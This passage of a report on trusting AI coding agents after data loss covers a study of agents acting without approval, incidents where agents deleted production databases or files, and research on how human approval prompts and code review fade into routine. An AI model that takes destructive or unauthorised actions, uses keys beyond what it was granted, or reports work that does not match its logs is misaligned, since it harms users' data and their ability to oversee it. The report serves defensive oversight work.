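Some users want to restrict an agent even though it has done no damage. Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without authorisation. They noticed it in a study where students used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how successful the agent had been, how far they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, among other things.

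| Task | Stakes | Researchers' label | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Reversible | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Irreversible | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | Reversible | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Reversible | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
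| Check which file to submit as coursework | High | Irreversible | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted OpenClaw least with the email, and this was by far the task where they most wanted to give approval. The agent had sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation as the riskiest part of the task. One said they had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have let a person review it first. Students reacted similarly, but more mildly, to the schedule. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for, though the schedule in it was useful.

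Pochampally and colleagues suggest that users withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to other people, and that high stakes alone don't have this effect. They base this on the contrast between the email and the coursework check, which had higher stakes but scored much like the easy tasks. But their table also labels the coursework check irreversible, so irreversibility alone doesn't seem enough to make students wary.

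The label probably refers to submitting the work, which can't be undone. But the agent only named a file, which the student could look at before acting. So the tasks differ in who took the final step, and also in whether another person saw the result and whether a mistake would be embarrassing. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of these differences, and claim only that something beyond high stakes must be involved.

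Task order is another problem, because every student did the email second, right after a simple file search, so it was the first time they saw the agent do something outside the computer. Some of the reaction may have been surprise, and it might have been weaker if the email had come last. The email also got the lowest score for success, so part of the drop in trust may reflect worse work. That explains the wish for approval much less well, since a student can want to see even a good email before it goes out.

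A cleaner experiment would keep the message the same and separately vary who receives it and whether it can be recalled. Some students' emails would go to a professor and others to the student's own second account, and half the emails in each group could be recalled for an hour. Pochampally and colleagues call for a design of this kind.

The answer matters for deletions because they are often irreversible but private. If people react mainly to irreversibility, they should be as wary of an agent that empties folders as of one that sends email. But the study does not rule out that they react mainly to other people seeing the result, in which case they may guard their outgoing email carefully and let the agent delete anything on their own disk.

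Strictly defined, delegation regret requires a good result, so most of the losses in the documented cases don't count. A better example would be an agent that deletes old files without asking and happens to remove only ones the user no longer needed. The near-miss experiments suggest that a harmless outcome can make people complacent, but these students were uneasy even though their emails only went to a test account. However, they gave their ratings within minutes, and nobody checked whether the unease lasted.

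None of the 20 students ruled out using the agent in future. Although none of them had lost anything, more would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks (nine) than use it for many day-to-day tasks (seven). Most had little experience with agents, and people with more to lose could answer differently.

### Use and trust among developers

Surveys of developers cover far more people, but they don't single out those who have lost data. The best known is the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its article *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* reports that use of AI rose from 76% to 84% between 2024 and 2025, while trust fell from 40% to 29%.

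The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* (2025) shows that the 84% includes 5.3% who only planned to use AI soon, so actual use was nearer 79%. The same article puts trust at 33%, down from 43%, while Stack Overflow's 2026 results give the 2025 figure as 31%. The fall looks real, but its exact size depends on which 2025 trust figure is used, even though they all come from the same survey.

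TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 17.2% of developers in the 2026 survey used no AI tools, so about 83% used them. That would be a modest rise from the earlier 79%, if the two years' questions are similar enough to compare.

Trust is impossible to compare across the two years. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announces that more than 87% of respondents now have some trust in AI's output, against 31% the year before. But the new question let people say under what conditions they trust it:

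- 48.0% trust it when they can easily verify the output.
- 16.3% trust it for many tasks but not for important work decisions.
- 16.3% trust it only for low-risk tasks.
- 12.3% do not trust it for most tasks.
- 6.6% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

The 87% includes everyone except those who don't trust AI for most tasks and a few who weren't sure or don't use it. A developer who checks every line might have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing her mind. The new question is still more useful, because it is closer to the decision a user faces after a loss. Only about one developer in 15 would trust AI with important decisions, and running a command that can delete a production database is surely such a decision.

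Developers' uses of AI are consistent with this. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of developers use AI to write code in areas they know and 61% use it for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Caution is at most part of the reason for the 20% figure, since many developers never work on production systems.

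Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users in the 2025 survey trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. The overall fall in trust as use spread is consistent with this if many of the newer users took up AI for reasons other than trust. As with the experienced users in Mittal and colleagues' survey, we can't tell whether frequent use builds trust or whether people who lose trust stop using AI daily.

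The sample is skewed. Our World in Data notes that respondents choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's website, blog or email list. In 2026, 64% said they were visiting the site less for simple questions, so developers who now take all their questions to an AI may be less likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also sells companies a product meant to supply AI tools with trusted knowledge, which gives it a reason to emphasise distrust. Because the survey takes a new sample each year, it can't be used to track what individual developers do after a deletion.

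### Why people keep using agents they don't trust

Many developers now depend on agents for much of their work. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers in 2026. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) reports that over half of the employed developers who use coding agents said they had done more than 60% of their development tasks with an agent's help in the past month. A developer who relies on an agent this much can't stop using it without missing deadlines or working much longer hours. She may also be less confident in her own ability if she hasn't done the job by hand for a year, and the older experiments found that people hand over work when they trust the machine more than themselves.

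Users also lose some of the time they save to reviewing and correcting the AI's work. Of the regular AI users in the same survey, 76% said they coded faster, but 58% said they spent more time reviewing what the AI produced and 42% said they spent more time correcting or rewriting it. A user who starts checking everything after a deletion might find that the agent saves her very little time, even if she had thought she couldn't do without it.

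People who work alone can depend on an agent even more. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who work by themselves rose from 3.9% to 10.5% in a year. In Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison says AI tools let him finish projects on his own that would once have needed a small team. Nobody can order people who work alone to keep using an agent after it deletes something, but they have no colleague to take over the work, and often nobody else would notice that the backups had stopped.

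Users can switch products to keep the benefits of delegating without relying on the agent that failed, but they then have to learn how a new tool works. In Stack Overflow's article on tools, the developer advocate Trisha Gee says she is reluctant to take up some AI programming because she is faster in the editor she already knows. Familiarity can also keep a person with an agent. It was the first reason Lemkin gave for staying with Replit, and he would also have had to move his databases and hosting. A developer whose agent runs in a terminal has less to move, perhaps a file of project rules and a few settings.

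Switching can't be very hard in practice, because developers change agents in large numbers. JetBrains found that the share of developers using Claude Code at work rose from 18% in January 2026 to 39% by mid-year, as ITmedia's *「毎日使う68％」 AIコーディングエージェントの現在地 プロフェッショナル開発者1万5000人に聞いた* (2026) reports. Codex rose from 3% to 16% and Cursor fell from 18% to 12%. Some of these people will have added a second agent rather than dropped the first, and the figures don't show why anyone changed. But a user who stays with an agent that deleted her data, and says switching is too hard, may be overestimating the difficulty.

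Users can also switch agents too readily after a deletion. Switching leaves any fault in their own setup in place, and they lose what they had learned about the old agent's weaknesses, even though the switch feels decisive.

Employees may not have a free choice, as Amazon's target for weekly use suggests. In JetBrains' survey, two-thirds of developers said that most coders at their organisation already use AI tools. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026) reports that 79% expect employers to require skill with such tools, up from 59% in 2024. That expectation is about employers in general, so it doesn't show how many developers have received such an order.

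Pressure to use AI can come from the industry as well as from a manager. Marc Backes, a software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur, says his manager isn't pushing him to use AI, but he feels that the industry is and that he will be left behind if he doesn't keep up. Someone who thinks this way could go back to an agent the day after it destroyed a week of their work.

Employees who can't refuse to use agents can often still choose what to use them for. By mid-2026, 75% of developers surveyed by JetBrains would let AI write tests and 50% would let it write an application's main logic, but only 43% would leave code review entirely to it. All three figures had risen within a year, with application logic up from 18%. Developers had become willing to hand over more work, even though many said they trusted the output only when they could check it. A badly written test can be thrown away, but checking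 an agent's work on a live database afterwards is too late to prevent damage. Employees who have to keep using an agent therefore benefit most from deciding beforehand what it can access there.

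## Setting limits and keeping watch after resuming

A user can resume delegating without trusting the agent any more than she did on the day it deleted her data. She can instead limit the harm it could do, as Mara did with her backup.

It makes sense to arrange a backup first, because it protects the data even when everything else has failed. Other safeguards make deletion harder or block the agent's access to the data.

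### An independent backup with a tested restore

A copy is safest where the agent's credentials don't work, such as in a second cloud account or on a disk that the user normally keeps unplugged. The time between copies determines how much recent work she can lose. If she makes one copy a night at 2 a.m. and the agent deletes her data at 11 p.m., she loses 21 hours of changes.

The only way to know that a backup works is to restore it. Grigorev describes in alexeyondata how he automated this test after the DataTalks.Club deletion. AWS takes its usual snapshot at 2 a.m., and an hour later a small program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program then counts the rows in one table to confirm that the database is readable. Finally, the workflow stops the new database and deletes the previous day's copy. He pays only for storage while the new copy is stopped,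 and he could switch to it if production went down.

The count confirms that one table survived. It wouldn't show that another table was empty, or that the counted table had lost half its rows, unless the program compared the number with the previous night's. A user also needs copies from several dates, because if she notices a deletion after three days, the newest copies will be missing the same data. Grigorev told Rootly that he also exports the database every night as separate files to S3, Amazon's storage service, where Terraform's destroy command can't affect them. He turned on versioning, which keeps earlier versions of a file after someone deletes it. The files seem to be in the same AWS account as the database, so a credential with full access to the account could still be used to delete both.

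For a small database, storage is cheap, and the main burden is the time it takes to set up the copies and check them. A backup like this would have saved most of the work of the developer who lost 48,218 files, because the only project history was in the folder the agent emptied. But it can't prevent the deletion or the hours of downtime that follow.

### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

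Deletion protection is a setting that stops a hosting service from deleting a database until someone turns the setting off. The only real drawback is an extra step when the owner wants to delete something. Grigorev enabled it in AWS and added a similar rule in Terraform. Either would probably have stopped the destroy command from deleting his database. He points out that someone can still remove both on purpose, so they mainly guard against accidents.

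With delayed deletion, the provider accepts the command but keeps the data for a while. Railway's 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS restore its data within minutes. The provider needs more storage, and the delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, which may not happen over a weekend.

Neither setting stops an agent from emptying the tables inside a database, but some database tools offer partial protection. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a new version of Prisma, a toolkit developers use to change a database's structure. If an update to a development database would destroy data, Prisma stops and lists the affected tables and columns, and a person's approval covers only those items. For production, developers write each change as a migration, a file of planned steps that Prisma runs only if the database is at the version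 the plan was written for. A plan written for a test copy would therefore fail on production before changing anything, provided the two were at different versions. Developers can also make Prisma reject a delete command that doesn't specify which rows to remove. These checks apply only to commands that go through Prisma, and Madden's account is partly an advertisement because he leads the team that builds it.

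### Separate production and development access

An agent can do most of its work on a development copy that can't connect to the live system. If Replit had separated its development and live databases in July 2025, its agent would have wiped only test records. The user has to pay for a second database and keep its structure the same as the live one's. Separate cloud accounts strengthen the separation, since a credential for one account normally doesn't work in the other.

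Grigorev decided against separate accounts. He told Rootly that he would use them if he had a team for each service, but that they involve too much administration for one person. He also declined Atlantis, a tool that can require approval for every production change, because he would have been approving his own requests. He did move his new website into its own Terraform project, so that destroying one project leaves the other intact.

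He openly accepts the remaining risk, which seems reasonable for a free course platform that could lose a day of homework without serious harm. Accepting the same risk would be harder to justify for a shop that takes payments all day.

A test copy can look separate from the live system and still be connected to it. The developer who lost 48,218 files had a test copy, but it contained links to the live folders. Before giving an agent a test copy, a user should check which database addresses, linked folders and outside services it uses, and what data it contains. Grigorev, for example, can turn his exported files into a local database of real student submissions for experiments. Changes to that database wouldn't damage the originals, but an agent working on the laptop might be able to read the students' work.

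### Narrowly scoped credentials

A credential's scope is the set of operations it permits, the resources it covers and how long it lasts. An agent that only investigates slow database queries needs only a read-only credential, which doesn't let it delete anything. For work that changes production, a careful team gives the agent a credential that lets it inspect the system and draft a plan, and a person carries out the plan with a separate, time-limited credential.

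Grigorev's habit of running Terraform commands himself is a manual version of this arrangement. He seems to enforce it through Claude Code's settings rather than through an AWS credential with fewer permissions, so the protection depends on him keeping those settings.

A token that could change only web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. Limiting permissions takes time, because someone has to work out which ones a task needs, and the agent will sometimes stop halfway because one is missing. When that happens, it is better to add only the missing permission, with an expiry date, than to grant every permission and remove the limit. The user should also revoke old keys and move the others out of folders that the agent can read, because otherwise the agent could find and use a more powerful one.

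Restricting access is firmer than giving an agent a list of forbidden commands, as Grigorev also concluded.

### How approving prompts becomes routine

The first limit people ask for is often a confirmation prompt. All 20 students whose agent sent an email without a preview objected to the missing confirmation, and Crane's first demand was a confirmation. A prompt is easy to add and would have given Grigorev a moment to reconsider the destroy command, but it works only if the person answering it reads it.

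Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of the commands an agent proposes are safe and deserve approval, so that rate alone doesn't show whether people would notice a dangerous one. To find out, the company had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session, but about 5% among testers who had seen 50 or more prompts.

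Approval prompts look alike, they interrupt other work, and approving is nearly always correct. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a user answers 100 a day, she will see a dangerous one about once every ten working days. After hundreds of harmless prompts, reading them feels like a waste of time. Many people then cut down on prompts. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used the bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. Nearly half of those who use Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and almost all of these people had a rule broad enough to allow nearly any command.

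The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own data. The testers had nothing to lose in a test environment. Someone who has just lost a database will presumably read the prompts more carefully, at least for a few weeks. The early and late figures may also describe different people, because testers who click through quickly see more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with auto mode, so it had a reason to make manual approval look bad. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. About one dangerous command in ten would still have got through, which is too many for a user without a backup.

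Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A plan comes at a natural pause and describes a whole piece of work, so it is easier to judge than a single command. But some of these rejections must be matters of taste, and most participants in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment trusted plans that contained flaws.

A user is more likely to pay attention to approval prompts if she sees fewer of them. She could let the agent read files and edit code under version control without asking, but require approval for anything that deletes stored data or changes production. Naming the system and the amount of data in the prompt would probably help, because "Delete 1,943,200 rows from production" is harder to approve absent-mindedly than the name of a command.

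### Whether experienced users are still watching

Anthropic's usage data also suggest that people who turn prompts off may still be supervising the agent. In its February 2026 analysis, Anthropic found that experienced users approve everything automatically more often but also interrupt Claude Code more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

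This has some merit, but interruptions may also have risen for other reasons. A user with prompts off can't redirect the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

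Speed is the bigger difficulty with deletions. Interrupting works well when an agent spends 20 minutes on the wrong approach, but the PocketOS database was gone in nine seconds. The user also has to recognise the problem, and Grigorev did not when the agent proposed the destroy command. Intervening when needed is therefore a sensible way to supervise only work that the user can undo.

Code reviewers may also pay less attention over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. A pull request is a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of a project. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific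 lines of code fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Reviewers with larger increases in approval rate tended to have larger drops in comments.

The reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone, since the approval rate for changes written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' changes had not become smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habituation, a weaker response to something after many repetitions, explains the pattern better than a justified rise in trust, because they would expect reviewers whose trust was justified to inspect the code as closely as before.

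That argument is weakened by the fact that better code gives reviewers less to comment on. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that all the agents received updates during the period. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) finds that the style of reviewers' comments also drifted, and suggests that this could give early warning of habituation. However, it uses the same collection of reviews, so it does not independently confirm the finding. Researchers would need to check whether the approved changes were good to distinguish good judgement from fading attention.

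### How professional developers keep control

Experienced developers rely on much more than prompts. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers each use agents for 45 minutes on tasks they chose, and surveyed 99 others. All had at least three years of professional experience.

The developers observed in the study gave the agent work in small pieces. Two had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at a time, and the typical developer asked for about two steps per prompt. All eleven who were building something new controlled its design, either by writing the plan themselves or by revising the agent's draft. Nine developers, all working in areas they knew well, reviewed every change. Three in unfamiliar areas did not always read the code, but they closely watched the agent's actions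 and the program's output. Some developers also used version control so they could return to an earlier state.

None of the 99 survey respondents said agents were suitable for fully autonomous work. Only a few mentioned operational tasks, and most who did were wary. Eight thought agents unsuitable for deployment and related infrastructure, while three thought them suitable. All eight who mentioned high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks considered agents unsuitable for them.

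This caution is more striking because Huang and colleagues recruited the survey respondents through AI-related projects, where they expected to find enthusiasts. But people probably work more carefully when a researcher is watching. The study also dates from autumn 2025, and since then agents have improved and developers delegate more.

These habits also suit code better than data. Code normally doesn't affect production until someone accepts and deploys it, so a developer can read it first, and version control can restore an old file. A command on a live database takes effect immediately, so the closest equivalent to reviewing code is to test the change on a copy of the database. Madden says Prisma is building a service that will copy the production database, try a migration on the copy and report what happened. It will also be able to run the real migration immediately after taking a backup.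 The service had not been released as of July 2026, but a user who already restores a nightly copy can test migrations on it by hand.

### Why steady reliability weakens monitoring

All of these habits take attention, and people watch a machine less closely when it keeps working. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviews research on this effect, called complacency. It occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention, it affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people miss a problem because an automated aid didn't report it, or follow the aid's bad advice. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias.

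The best-known experiment on complacency is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for faults. Participants were supposed to catch the faults that the system missed. For one group, the system's reliability stayed the same throughout. For another, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

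Participants caught 82% of the faults the automation missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was their only task, participants caught these faults very well under either condition, so the gauges were not hard to read.

A developer who writes an email while her agent works in another window is in much the same position as the participants who were steering. Her task may be harder in one respect, because the simulator's faults came often enough to keep people in practice, whereas she might go years without seeing a destructive command. A clean record suggests that the agent is reliable, but it also makes her less likely to notice the first failure.

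One way to prevent complacency is to give people the job back from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes this method as well established and reproduces its effect in a computer model of human performance. A user could make every tenth database change by hand, which would also maintain her skill and her confidence in it. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI agents. People can delete databases too, so the manual changes need the same backup as the agent's.

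### Checking whether returning trust is calibrated

A user can't easily tell from the inside whether she trusts the agent because it has earned it or because she has stopped looking. To find out, she has to write down what she expects and compare it with what happened. The record can be short:

- For each session, she notes the date, the model version, the kind of task, and whether the agent could reach production.
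- For prompts, she counts how many she approved and how many she rejected.
- For each unwanted action, she notes what the agent tried to do and whether a limit stopped it.
- For each restore drill, she notes how long it took, the date of the newest record and the number of rows in the main tables.

Each week she picks five sessions at random and reads the log of commands, not the agent's summary. If she didn't pick at random, she would check the sessions she already suspects. She looks for actions outside the task, deletions she did not approve, and reports that don't match the log. After four weeks she has a sample of 20. Suppose she wrote down beforehand that she expected one of the 20 to have a problem. If four or more do, her trust was almost certainly too high, because with a true rate of one in 20 she would find that many less than 2% of the time. If she expected five problems and found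 none, she may be supervising more than she needs to.

Reviewing a sample of 20 sessions is more likely to catch common faults than rare ones. If one session in 20 contains an unauthorised action, the sample has a 64% chance of including at least one such session. If the rate is one in 1,000, the chance is about 2%. But even small violations can reveal a serious risk, because an agent that deletes scratch files without asking in a test copy might do the same with files that matter.

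She also needs to check her own attention. Yu and colleagues suggest a second look whenever one reviewer approves a long run of changes, and a chart showing reviewers their approval rate beside the defects found later. Someone who normally rejects 3% of prompts has only about a 5% chance of approving the next 100 in a row, so after a run that long she has reason to reread some of them. A team can test its attention more directly using Anthropic's method, by occasionally showing a colleague a fake prompt that should obviously be refused.

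It is best to decide in advance what will lead to tighter limits, because after a near miss it is tempting to make an exception.

| What the record shows | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used access that nobody gave it | It may do so on any task | Revoke that access the same day, even if nothing was lost |
| More problems in the sample than expected | Trust is too high for that kind of task | Move the task back to a test copy |
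| A very long run of approvals, or two missed weekly samples | The user has probably stopped checking | Narrow the agent's access instead of promising to pay attention |
| A restore drill failed | A deletion would now cost far more | Keep the agent away from production until a restore works |
| The vendor replaced the model | The old record counts for less | Start again with work that is easy to undo |

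Restore drills can reveal failing backups before an agent deletes anything. A drill would have exposed GitLab's before its 2017 deletion. Once a month, the user can restore a backup to a separate database, time the restore, and compare the row counts with the live database and with last month's drill. The comparison may also uncover a deletion that nobody has noticed. If last month's copy has 4,000 invoices from the spring and the live database has 3,200, she can find out what happened to the other 800 while she still has a copy of them.
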